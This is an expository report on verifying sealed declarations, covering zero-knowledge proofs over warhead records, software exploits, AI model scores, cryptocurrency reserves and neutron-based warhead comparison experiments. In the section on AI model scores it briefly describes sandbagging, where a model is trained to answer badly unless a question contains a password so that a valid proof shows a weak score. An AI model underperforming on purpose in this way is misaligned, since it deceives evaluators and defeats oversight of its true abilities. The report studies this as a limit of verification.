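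Honest owners will sometimes break a rule. In one example, Russia moves a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, a trip that must take 72 to 80 hours under the treaty, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that the new entry obeys the rules, so it proves instead that it has flagged an exception, and it opens the field that contains the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

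#### Opening single fields

At agreed intervals, each side can also challenge the other to open particular fields. Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of active status at its Pantex plant in Texas, sends Russia a root, repairs the warhead and sends another root. Russia later asks for the place, the operation and the link to the previous entry under the second root. The United States opens those three fields and gives Russia the hashes that connect them to the root.

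Russia now knows that the second entry describes maintenance at Pantex and which earlier root belongs to the same warhead. It can infer from the treaty's rules that the earlier entry must give the same place and an inactive status, so the host reveals more than the fields it opens. Repeated challenges could gradually disclose where a side keeps its warheads and how it moves them. Setting the number of challenges therefore requires balancing confidence against secrecy.

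#### Two hash functions and the cost of a proof

Each state worries that the other's official hash function might contain a hidden weakness. Perry and Zhukov's system hashes every value with both SHA-256, an American standard, and GOST R 34.11-94, a Russian one, and joins the two outputs. To replace an entry without changing its hash, a cheater would have to find a substitute that produces the same output as the original under both functions.

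This protects against forgery but does less for secrecy. Anyone who could work backwards from either half of the output could learn what was in the entry, even if the other half remained secure. Philippe and colleagues refer to more complex combinations that keep each necessary property as long as one of the functions has it.

Using two functions also makes proofs slower. A proof about one item in a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 equations with SHA-256 alone, compared with about 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The full system uses about 23 million equations per country. Perry and Zhukov tested it on 92 Russian and 59 American cases, using a rented cloud server with 64 gigabytes of memory.

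| Step | Average result |
|---|---|
| Working out the values for the equations | Just under 4.5 minutes |
| Making the proof | About 33 minutes |
| Checking the proof | Under 25 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |

At that speed, one server working on one proof at a time could handle about 39 entries a day. Perry and Zhukov estimate storage needs for a treaty with 10,000 entries a day. Handling that many would take about 260 such servers, a small expense for a nuclear-armed state. Storing what the other side sends would take only about 22 gigabytes over 30 years.

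The proof system, Groth16, also depends on public parameters that must be generated in advance. Kassaras and Maglaras (2020) warn in *ZKPs* that anyone who obtained the secret values used to generate such parameters could make convincing proofs of false statements. Rivals would have to generate the parameters jointly, so that a forger would need both sides' secrets.

#### The record and the warhead

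Even a perfect proof covers only the record. Perry and Zhukov assume that the entries come from the two countries' existing inventory systems, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia, and that both countries have good reasons to keep these accurate. A country with false records could lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice that the records did not match what was happening.

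A state has good reason to keep one accurate database, since it could otherwise lose track of a weapon, but it could keep a second, false one to supply the proofs. Foreign surveillance would deter this better if it revealed enough. Satellites can detect a convoy, but as Perry and Zhukov acknowledge, they cannot show whether it is carrying nuclear or conventional weapons.

In a simulated settlement, a host would be tempted to declare warheads it doesn't have. A warhead that exists only in a database can have a perfect passport, with plausible journeys, battery changes on schedule and two different people at every handover. To expose it, an inspector would have to open an entry, go to the location and examine whatever is there. The passport makes this visit more useful because the host would have had to invent the warhead's history long before it knew which warhead the inspector would choose,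 and would now need a physical object that fitted that history.

The proofs also don't show how many warheads there are, which is the number a simulator would need most. Each proof compares an entry with its predecessor, so a series of them shows only that the changes were legal. In principle, an owner could make a larger proof that its sealed records include at least 400 different warheads with active status. This would set a minimum for the number of records, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the warheads existed.

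### Proving that an exploit works

The gap between the record and the object is much smaller for an exploit, because an exploit is itself information. Someone who can show that a secret input breaks a known program has shown that they have the exploit.

*Cheesecloth* (2023), by Cuéllar and colleagues, addresses a dilemma for people who find flaws in important software. If they publish a flaw, attackers can use it, but if they tell only the company responsible, the company may ignore them. A zero-knowledge proof could convince the public that the flaw exists without showing how to exploit it.

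The program is public, but the input that triggers the flaw is secret. The finder runs the program on that input and records the state of the machine after every instruction. A circuit checks that each state follows correctly from the one before, and that at some point the program does something it should never do, such as writing outside its allotted memory. The finder proves that such a record exists without revealing it.

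Cuéllar and colleagues applied the method to flaws that developers had already fixed in the image converter GRIT, the widely used video package FFmpeg, and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which allowed an attacker to send a short message, claim that it was long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Heartbleed does not crash the program, so the proof has to show that private data reached the attacker. According to a summary on the blog dybilar, the Heartbleed run took 1.3 million instructions. An ordinary processor executes that many in about a thousandth of a second, so attacks that take minutes or hours would be much harder to prove.

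An attacker often has a compiled program but not its source code. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that it is practical to prove exploits using only the compiled program, without restricting the proof to a few types of flaw.

These proofs establish that an input breaks a particular copy of a program. A rival may be running a different version or protecting the program with other defenses. The difference between the tested program and the one in use is smallest for smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain such as Ethereum and often control large sums of money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that a secret series of transactions would drain a contract's funds. The proofs reveal only a summary of the blockchain before and after the attack. Because they use the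 same rules as the real blockchain, the attack would work there too, provided that nothing affecting the contract had changed in the meantime.

A military network has no public copy to test an exploit against. In the earlier example, South would need North's cooperation to prove that its exploit worked on North's actual systems, and asking would give North the same warning as the proof.

#### A forged proof from a faulty simulator

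In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result it considered too dangerous to publish in full. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption with fewer resources. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* explains that they proved they had the necessary circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, without revealing its details. The circuit performed one central step of the attack. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography company, the proof established that the circuit was no larger than Google claimed and gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs.

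Google could not choose the inputs freely. The Fiat-Shamir method uses a hash function to generate the tests that an inspector would otherwise choose, so the prover does not need to interact with one. A circuit that failed on 1 percent of inputs would have practically no chance of passing 9,024 random tests, and one that failed on 0.1 percent would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. If a live inspector chose the inputs, a cheat would be unlikely to succeed even with the second circuit. But a prover working alone can keep making trivial changes to the circuit, each of which produces a new set of inputs, until it passes. Proofs without a live inspector therefore need more tests to give the same protection.

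The more serious problem was that the proof only showed what a program had reported, as Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) points out. Google had written the program, a simulator, to read a secret circuit, test it and report the resources it needed. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, therefore looked for an input that would make the simulator report the wrong figures. They found errors in its code and, by their account, used them to forge a proof of better figures than Google's.

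If a war simulator accepts sealed declarations, a party might submit one that exploits an error in the simulator instead of one that describes its forces. Its rival would receive a valid proof that the simulator had produced the verdict, but could not inspect the declaration to see what had led to it. Both sides would need to check the simulator for such errors beforehand, and each might keep quiet about any it found.

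The software that produces the proofs can also contain errors. Google's simulator ran inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that almost any ordinary program ran correctly. A compiler first translates the program into instructions for the machine, and the proof covers only those instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, the machine can produce a valid proof of a calculation that nobody intended. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this problem. In one case, a program that should have darkened an image certified the original image as the darkened version.

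*Proving the Wrong Program* also describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost Payy, a payment service, about $1.9 million. Payy's own rules were correct, but the proof system underneath them had an error. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that make software misbehave, to look for flaws in zkVMs. The calculated chance that a false claim will pass assumes that the software has no such flaws. For a settlement with more at stake than any payment service, an undiscovered error would probably be much more likely than someone breaking the mathematics.

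### Proving an AI model's score

An AI system might want to declare that it has a model capable of planning military operations, writing exploits or designing weapons. Showing a rival the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, would let the rival copy the model. The system can avoid this by proving the model's score on a test without revealing the weights.

The owner first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the owner cannot train the model on them. The owner runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score, without revealing the weights.

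The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares systems that make proofs about AI models. One of them, zkLLMPoT, proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs that an auditor selects. For a passage of 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times were measured on a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and cover only some of the model's operations. Checking each proof takes less than half a second. Generating proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 such passages would therefore take about 36 hours on one chip, which is slow but feasible.

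That test measures how well a model handles text that the auditor supplies. Most tests of advanced ability require a model to write long answers, and proving those is harder. DeepProve can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. A thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would take it about four days. The company behind another system, Attestable, claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, the same task would take a little over five hours. Xia and colleagues note that the claimed speed comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. The leading models are probably much larger than 31 billion parameters, and they may write millions of tokens on one difficult task.

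Proving how the owner trained a model takes even longer. One system for proving fine-tuning, in which developers adjust an existing model, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 122 seconds per step, proving a thousand steps would take about 34 hours.

Most of these systems also convert the model's numbers to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which are easier to handle in a proof. The proof then applies to a slightly altered copy of the model, whose score may differ from the original's.

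#### What a score leaves out

A proof makes the arithmetic behind a score certain, but the score still depends on which questions were chosen. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its success rate on all questions of that kind probably lies between about 57 and 63 percent. The designers of the simulator would have to determine separately whether success on the questions would translate into success in a war.

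The score is also a lower bound on ability. The same weights may do better with different instructions, more time to work or tools such as a search engine, and further training can bring out abilities that the test did not reveal. The owner can make the model fail on purpose, for example by training it to answer badly unless the question contains a password. A proof of the poor score would still be valid, because the committed weights did produce it. The proof also does not rule out a second, stronger model that the owner never committed to.

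A lower bound is enough to catch a party that exaggerates, because the party cannot prove the score it claims. But a party that wants to look weak can submit a proof of a mediocre score, and its rival has no cryptographic way to detect that it could have scored higher. A high score also does not prove that the party has enough chips to run a million copies of the model.

### Proofs of reserves: a system in everyday use

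Cryptocurrency exchanges already use sealed records to prove what they own. Many began to publish "proofs of reserves" after FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 without enough money to repay its customers. An exchange publishes such a proof to show that it has at least as many coins as it owes.

An exchange can prove fairly easily that it controls coins. Anyone can see how many coins each address on a public blockchain holds, and the exchange signs a message with the secret keys for its addresses. This establishes a lower bound on its holdings without an inspector's visit, because a cryptocurrency has no physical form apart from the blockchain record.

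To show what it owes, the exchange puts its customers' balances in a Merkle tree where each node holds a hash and the total of the balances below it. Suppose four customers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The first pair adds up to 30 and the second to 70, so the root shows a total of 100. The exchange gives the customer with 40 coins the hash and balance of the neighboring account and the hash and total of the other pair. She can then check that the total of 100 includes her 40. An exchange with only 60 coins could try to hide the shortfall by inventing a customer with a balance of −40, so some exchanges add a zero-knowledge proof that no balance is negative.

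If the exchange leaves customers out, it risks one of them checking. If it omits 1,000 accounts and each owner has a 1 percent chance of checking, the chance that none of them notices is less than 1 in 20,000. The exchange can reduce this risk by omitting accounts that nobody has used for years.

The exchange can still borrow the coins it lacks. If it owes its customers 100 coins and has 60, it can borrow 40, sign for all 100 and return the 40 the next morning. During the loan it owes 140, but the tree still shows 100 because the lender is not a customer. In March 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, warned investors that these reports may not cover an exchange's other debts or reveal whether it has borrowed the assets.

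A party could use both tricks when declaring its military strength, by counting missiles borrowed from an ally and leaving out a promise to send aircraft elsewhere. Surprise checks make borrowing harder, because the borrowed assets have to be available all the time. An agreement can also lock the assets in place until the settlement is complete. Software can easily freeze coins, but locking up missiles requires seals and guards.

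Unlisted obligations are harder to find because showing that there are none requires proving an upper bound. An exchange's customers can help, since each has a reason to check that the exchange has counted what it owes her. A military has no such customers to check its fuel shortages and promises to allies, and the people who know about them usually have strong reasons to keep them secret.

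## Laboratory tests of warhead comparison by neutron radiography

A state that declares 100 nuclear warheads for a simulated war might own only 60 and have 40 dummies. Disarmament inspectors also worry about dummies, because a state that has promised to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. In both cases the state wants a fake to pass as genuine, so tests designed for disarmament also address exaggerated declarations.

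One such test uses neutron radiography, which works much like an X-ray. A beam of neutrons passes through an object, the denser and thicker parts stop more of them, and detectors on the far side record a shadow image. A radiograph of a warhead would reveal design secrets. The method Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014 lets an inspector compare an item's radiograph with a template's without seeing either one.

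### The secret preload

The method needs a detector that adds each new exposure to the earlier ones. A bubble detector does this with a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid held above its boiling point. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet may vaporize into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The tube has no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy.

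An inspection goes as follows:

1. The inspector selects a template, and the two sides bring it to the test site in a sealed container, along with the items to be checked.
2. The two sides agree on N, the average number of bubbles that the beam would produce in a detector with nothing in the way.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the detectors should go.
4. The host knows from her own measurements that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make about n bubbles at a given position. In private, she exposes the detector for that position to neutrons until it holds about N − n bubbles, and covers it so that nobody can see them. She prepares one set of detectors for each item.
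5. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which item, including the template.
6. The host exposes each item to the beam, while both sides measure the beam with their own instruments.
7. The two sides uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

If N is 5,000 and a thick part of the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,000 bubbles, the host preloads the detector behind it with 4,000. Behind a thinner part that lets through enough for 3,500, the host preloads 1,500. The preloads form a negative of the radiograph, so a genuine item brings every detector to about 5,000 bubbles.

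#### Why the total reveals nothing

Neutron counts vary by chance. A detector that records m bubbles on average records exactly k with probability e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, the Poisson distribution. Its variance is also m, so its standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, is √m.

When two independent Poisson counts are added, the total is also Poisson, and its mean is the sum of their means. The proof uses the generating function, the sum of P(k)zᵏ over every possible count k, which for a Poisson count with mean m equals e^(m(z − 1)). Adding independent counts multiplies their generating functions, so the preload and the exposure together give

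e^((N − n)(z − 1)) × e^(n(z − 1)) = e^(N(z − 1))

Because n cancels, the total has the same distribution however many neutrons the item lets through, so the inspector could have generated equally informative numbers on his own computer.

This works only if the preload is noisy. If the host put exactly 4,000 bubbles in the first detector, the total would still average 5,000, but its standard deviation would be about 32 instead of 71, because only the exposure would vary. An inspector who saw enough repeated totals could work out n from their spread. Making the preload with a neutron beam automatically gives it the right amount of noise.

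In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser call a physical proof perfectly zero-knowledge if the inspector's observations have the same distribution for every object that satisfies the claim. Two warheads built from the same plans are never quite identical, so the paper also defines a weaker, statistical version, in which the distributions only have to be too similar to tell apart.

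#### How large a difference stands out

With N = 5,000, the standard deviation is about 71 counts, or 1.4 percent of N. A fake that changes the expected count at one detector by 212, or 4.2 percent of N, shifts it by three standard deviations. If the genuine warhead lets through 30 percent of the neutrons at that point, the fake would have to let through less than about 26 percent or more than about 34 percent to cause a shift that large.

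An array of detectors needs a stricter threshold for each one, because with more detectors, at least one is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. With 367 detectors, a genuine item would produce at least one reading beyond three standard deviations about 63 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about 2 percent, but a difference confined to one detector then has to be 283 counts, or 5.7 percent, to reach the threshold.

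An array is much better at finding small differences that affect many detectors. If 100 detectors all shift in the same direction, a shift of 21 counts each, or 0.4 percent, moves their sum by three standard deviations. If some rise while others fall, the shifts may cancel in the sum, so the inspector squares each detector's deviation from N and adds the squares. A shift of about 46 counts per detector, or 0.9 percent, then also reaches three standard deviations. Longer exposures help too, since quadrupling N halves the smallest percentage change that the inspector can detect.

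#### What the inspector's choice adds

A host with a fake could preload a set of detectors with the negative of the fake. If she controlled which set went with which item, every total would come out at N. Because step 5 assigns the sets at random, she would succeed only by chance, as with the choice of buckets in the marble game.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated a cheating host's chances of success. Suppose there are M items, including the template, s of them are fakes, and the host brings s sets of detectors that match the fakes. The probability that the inspector pairs every fake with a matching set is 1/C(M, s), where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from M. With five fakes among ten items, that is 1 in 252. The host does best with one fake or nine, because then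 only one set has to end up in the right place, and she succeeds 1 time in 10.

If an item with the wrong preload still passes with probability β, the host escapes with probability at most

1/M + β(1 − 1/M)

For ten items and β = 0.1, the chance that cheating goes undetected is 19 percent, which Philippe and colleagues think might be low enough to deter it. A second independent round would reduce the chance to less than 4 percent. But a party that wants to exaggerate its arsenal would always choose nine fakes over one, because the risk is the same and the gain is nine times as large. A penalty for each fake discovered would therefore deter it better than a fixed penalty for failing the test.

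The host can also avoid the gamble by preloading every set halfway between the negative of the genuine item and that of the fake. The total count for every item then differs from N by half the difference between the two negatives, whichever set the inspector assigns to it. Detecting a deviation half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many counts, and Philippe and colleagues rely on repeated tests to detect this kind of cheating.

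### Simulated inspections

The first evidence that the method could detect a fake came from computer simulations. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston modeled the British Test Object, an unclassified set of concentric shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It is about 19 centimeters across and includes polystyrene, aluminum, graphite, steel and 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, but no nuclear material. The simulated neutrons had an energy of 14.1 million electronvolts (MeV), which allows them to pass through thick metal.

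The simulated cheat replaced the tungsten rings with lead rings of the same size. N was 1,000, and the researchers set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail by chance. A test comparing the average squared deviation with its expected value needed 60 to 65 detectors to keep the chance of missing the fake below 1 percent. Some other statistical tests needed as many as 150. The full array had 367 detectors, so the researchers could reduce the chances of both failing a genuine item and missing a fake.

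*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, by the same researchers, raised N to 5,000 and simulated a subtler cheat, the removal of a 36-degree segment of the outer tungsten ring. The segment weighed 543 grams, or 7 percent of the object's tungsten. The researchers concluded that the method could discriminate well between genuine and altered objects. However, these simulations assume that the apparatus works as intended, and the 2013 version also left out neutrons that bounce off the room's walls into the detectors.

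#### Swapping isotopes

Replacing tungsten with lead is much easier to detect than replacing one isotope of uranium with another. Uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb and uranium-238 cannot do so alone, but 14.1 MeV neutrons split both at similar rates. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They note that the two isotopes multiply neutrons differently inside a warhead, a difference that detectors to the side of the beam could measure, and they suggest adding a lower-energy beam.

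Glaser and Goldston's 2015 talk on *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* describes how that would work. The neutrons in the second beam have about 0.3 MeV of energy, and the detectors respond only to neutrons above 0.5 MeV, so they count the faster neutrons released when atoms split but not the beam itself. The researchers simulated this with an 8-centimeter ball of plutonium containing 93.7 percent plutonium-239, and with a fake containing 81.2 percent.

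Hiding the measurement makes this test less sensitive. The genuine ball produced about 1,540 bubbles per detector, and the preload raised the total to N = 10,000. The noise on that total is 100 counts, compared with about 39 if the inspector could count the 1,540 directly. If the number of bubbles fell in proportion to the plutonium-239, the fake would produce about 205 fewer per detector. That difference is two standard deviations at one detector, but more than six across ten. Danagoulian and colleagues designed a different test, which checks composition as well as structure.

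### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues then tried the preload method with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of 2-inch aluminum and steel cubes under an aluminum hood. An inch of steel stops 44 percent of 14 MeV neutrons and an inch of aluminum 27 percent, so a steel cube lets through about 31 percent and an aluminum cube about 53 percent. The cubes stood between the neutron source and a single row of seven bubble detectors, which were about 110 centimeters from the source.

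The researchers first took ten radiographs of the template to work out the preloads. They preloaded detectors with the template's negative and tested five patterns, one identical to the template and four altered. Each exposure lasted about four minutes and brought the count to about 120 bubbles, including the preload. They kept the count low because bubbles in a crowded tube hide one another in photographs, and they corrected for any that were still hidden. They repeated each test ten times and added the results, for an N of 1,191.

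They scored each pattern by squaring the deviation from N at each detector, dividing it by the variance they expected from noise, and adding the seven results. A genuine item should score about 7.

| Pattern | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the template | 6.60 | 47 percent |
| Left and right reversed | 453.35 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
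| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.88 | 1.3 percent |

The test clearly detected the first three alterations. It would also catch the aluminum substitution if the two sides set the threshold at a 5 percent risk of failing a genuine item, but not if they accepted only a 1 percent risk. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

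Longer measurements for the detector calibration and the template would also reduce the noise. These two steps raised the predicted noise to about 54 counts per detector, or 4.6 percent, from 35 counts, or 2.9 percent, in an ideal test with the same N. But at the rate in this experiment, reaching an N of 5,000 would take nearly three hours of exposure for each item in each position.

The researchers also checked whether the noise revealed any information. They resampled their data 1,000 times and found that the variance matched the average count, as the Poisson distribution requires. The genuine pattern's deviations were also about the size they had predicted.

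The experiment provides good evidence that preloading works, but the test was much easier than a real inspection would be. It used one beam energy, one orientation and no nuclear material. The altered patterns were all tested on detectors preloaded for the template, so the experiment did not cover a host who had prepared a negative of her fake. The 1-in-M calculation covers that case only if the host cannot find out or influence the inspector's choice. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* also lists the safety of exposing actual warheads to a neutron beam among the unresolved questions.

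### What a proof about objects has to assume

Cryptographers normally prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge by reasoning about messages, but warhead inspections involve physical objects. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gave the first formal treatment of zero-knowledge proofs for physical objects. It compares the real inspection with an imaginary one in which a trusted third party examines the items and tells the inspector only whether the claim is true. The real inspection is zero-knowledge if someone with only that answer could produce observations that nobody could distinguish from the inspector's.

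This comparison separates a protocol into a logical layer and a physical layer. The logical layer treats sealing a container, for example, as an idealized operation after which nobody can look inside without everyone finding out. A mathematical proof can then show that the protocol is secure if each operation behaves as described, but only physical tests can confirm that the operations behave that way.

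Their model also assumes that a cheat wants to avoid being caught. An ordinary mathematical proof protects a secret that the inspector has no way to compute, whereas an inspector could break open a container. In the model, he can do this and learn the secret, but the host then knows that he cheated.

The preload method depends on demanding physical assumptions. Old bubbles must be indistinguishable from new ones, or the inspector could subtract the preload. He must also be unable to measure how radioactive the detectors have become. The detectors' sensitivity must not change between the preload and the exposure. Temperature affects sensitivity, so Philippe and colleagues monitored the temperature throughout their experiment.

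#### A leak in the original marble game

The formal analysis showed a small leak in the 2012 version of the marble game, in which the host adds a random number of marbles to hide how many she has. Suppose each container can hold up to 50 marbles and she adds between 0 and 999. If the inspector counts 12, he knows the container originally held no more than 12. Fisch and colleagues show that the leak is at most the container's capacity divided by the range of the random number, or 5 percent in this example. Repeating the game often enough would reveal the secret.

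They fixed this by having the host prepare two pairs of bins. Suppose the secret number x is between 0 and 99. The host chooses a random r in the same range, puts r marbles in each bin of one pair and r + 100 in each bin of the other. She uses whichever pair brings the total to between 100 and 199. If x is 30 and r is 80, she uses the first pair, for a total of 110. If r is 50, the first pair would give only 80, so she uses the second, for a total of 180. Every total from 100 to 199 is equally likely whatever x is, so the inspector learns nothing about x from the total.

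As in the 2012 version, the host prepares several sets, and the inspector opens all but one. The inspector also chooses which container's marbles go into which of the last two bins. With k sets, a host whose containers hold different numbers of marbles passes with probability at most 1/(2k), or 5 percent for ten sets.

Fisch and colleagues adapted this to radiographs. For each set of preloaded detectors, the inspector tosses a coin to decide whether to check the preloads or use the detectors to radiograph the two objects at a random angle. If different objects produce equal counts at a fraction β of angles, a cheating host goes undetected for k rounds with probability at most ((1 + β)/2)ᵏ. With β = 0.5, this probability is less than 6 percent after ten rounds.

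This version is perfectly secret in theory, but it requires the two counts to be exactly equal. Two identical objects that each let through enough neutrons for 1,000 bubbles on average would produce the same count less than 1 percent of the time. The inspector could accept counts that are close, but Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that he would then learn the difference between the counts. Topping up the detectors to a fixed average of N suits noisy measurements better and avoids the leak in the 2012 game. The framework also lacks a general theory of how to prove any given physical property, as the same researchers note in their 2015 follow-up, *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits*.

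### When a test goes wrong

The protocol guarantees secrecy only if the host follows it without mistakes. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, give the extreme case of a neutron source that never turns on. The inspector would uncover the detectors and see the entire preload, which is the negative of the warhead's radiograph. A beam slightly too weak or too strong would reveal a fainter version.

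An alignment error too small to notice in one test can reveal the item's internal boundaries over many, even if every test passes. If the item is slightly to one side of where the host expected it when she prepared the preloads, each internal boundary leaves a line of detectors with too many bubbles next to a line with too few. Suppose poor alignment adds 10 bubbles to a detector where N is 5,000. That is a seventh of a standard deviation in a single test, but more than four standard deviations when averaged over 900 tests with the same error, which is enough for the inspector to see where the boundary is.

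Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested several ways to limit such leaks. One was for the host to shuffle the detectors before the inspector counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would see how many detectors had unexpected counts but not where they had been. The statistical tests in the 2013 simulations ignore position, so they would work just as well. But the inspector could no longer notice that the suspicious detectors were next to each other, which is itself evidence of a fake.

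The host could also check the results first. To stop her from altering them, the two sides would photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would examine the detectors alone and, if she found no pattern, release them to the inspector, who would compare them with the photographs. Alternatively, the two sides could divide the detectors, and the host would read her share before the inspector read his.

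Checking the results before releasing them protects an honest host from her own mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest host hide failures. Suppose a dishonest host has one fake and one template, so she passes half the time. If she can blame a failed round on poor alignment and withdraw the results, she can try again. Three withdrawals would give her four attempts and raise her chance of passing from 50 to about 94 percent. The parties would therefore have to count withdrawn results against the host, or limit withdrawals so strictly that an honest host would sometimes have to release a damaging image.

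Philippe and colleagues suggest that the risk of exposing secrets may deter cheating, because a mismatch between the preload and the item reveals information about both. The deterrent is weaker if the host's fakes are crude and the preloads reveal little about a real warhead. The risk may also discourage honest hosts from taking part, especially those with only one or two warhead designs to protect.

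Repeating the test also takes much longer than repeating a calculation. Marleau and colleagues expect each measurement to take from tens of minutes to several hours, and doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen per object. Testing a large group together is more efficient, because a host with a single fake and a matching preload would escape detection through a lucky assignment only about 4 percent of the time if the group had 26 items, including the template.

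Each round of testing also depends on the trusted warhead that serves as the template. In other template systems, inspectors can store a measurement of a trusted warhead and compare later items with that. Marleau and colleagues point out that here the warhead has to be present at every inspection, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has replaced it in between. Philippe and colleagues propose that the host make her preparatory radiographs with other warheads, so that the template can stay under seal. If the host replaced the template even once, every dummy built to match the replacement would pass from then on.

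## Laboratory tests that identify isotopes, and instruments both sides can trust

Tests that use fast neutrons can barely distinguish one isotope of plutonium from another, so a cheating host could build dummies from reactor-grade plutonium. This material is easier to obtain than weapon-grade plutonium and contains roughly 40 to 60 percent plutonium-239, compared with more than 90 percent in weapon-grade. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have developed two tests that could detect the substitution. Both rely on resonances, the energies at which a nucleus absorbs a photon or a neutron far more readily than at others. Each isotope has its own set of resonances, so the energies missing from a beam after it passes through an object indicate which isotopes are inside.

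### A hidden foil

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a photon at one of its resonant energies and then emits another. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed sending a beam of high-energy X-rays through a warhead, where each isotope absorbs some of the photons at its own resonant energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing the same isotopes, and the foil re-emits photons at those energies. Detectors count the photons from the foil, while thick lead shields them from the warhead.

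The more plutonium-239 the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at the plutonium-239 resonances. But the signal also depends on how much plutonium-239 is in the foil, which only the host knows. The signal is roughly T × F, where T is the fraction of resonant photons that the warhead lets through and F is the foil's response to them. A signal of 0.2 could mean T is 0.5 and F is 0.4, or T is 0.8 and F is 0.25. Danagoulian (2020), in *Verification of Arms Control Treaties with Resonance Phenomena*, compares this to an equation with two unknowns.

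The inspector can still compare two warheads if the foil stays the same. Suppose the template gives a signal of 0.2 and a candidate gives 0.24. The candidate must let through 20 percent more resonant photons, so it contains too little of the isotope. To catch fakes with the right materials in the wrong arrangement, the two sides repeat the comparison at random angles, and the host can supply a new foil for each angle.

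The 2016 proposal tested the idea in simulations of a Soviet warhead. According to MIT News, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes more than 99.9 percent of the time. Slides by Danagoulian show that replacing the plutonium with uranium-238 shifted the strongest signal by 107 standard deviations, while using a different grade of plutonium shifted it by 14.6.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian then tested the method in a laboratory (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2018). The stand-in warhead was 3.18 millimeters of depleted uranium, which is almost all uranium-238, between two sheets of plastic that represented the explosive. In the spoof, 5.29 millimeters of lead replaced the uranium. Both objects had the same weight of heavy metal per unit of area to within 1 percent, so an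 ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the substitution. The "foil" was a stack of plates containing 3.18 millimeters of uranium and 63.5 millimeters of aluminum.

Testing each object took about an hour. The researchers added up the strengths of six uranium-238 lines in the object's spectrum (peaks at the isotope's resonances) and compared the total with the template's.

| Object | Template | Difference, in standard deviations |
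|---|---|---|
| All uranium replaced with lead | Single thickness of uranium | 7.9 |
| The same spoof, measured again | Single thickness | 9.8 |
| Genuine object | Single thickness | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead | Double thickness | 10.7 |
| Half the uranium replaced with lead | Double thickness | 4.6 |

With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, every spoof fails and the genuine object passes. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5 for parties that most want to avoid failing genuine warheads, but the half-lead spoof would have passed at that threshold. The genuine object's score of 1.7 came mainly from day-to-day changes in the beam.

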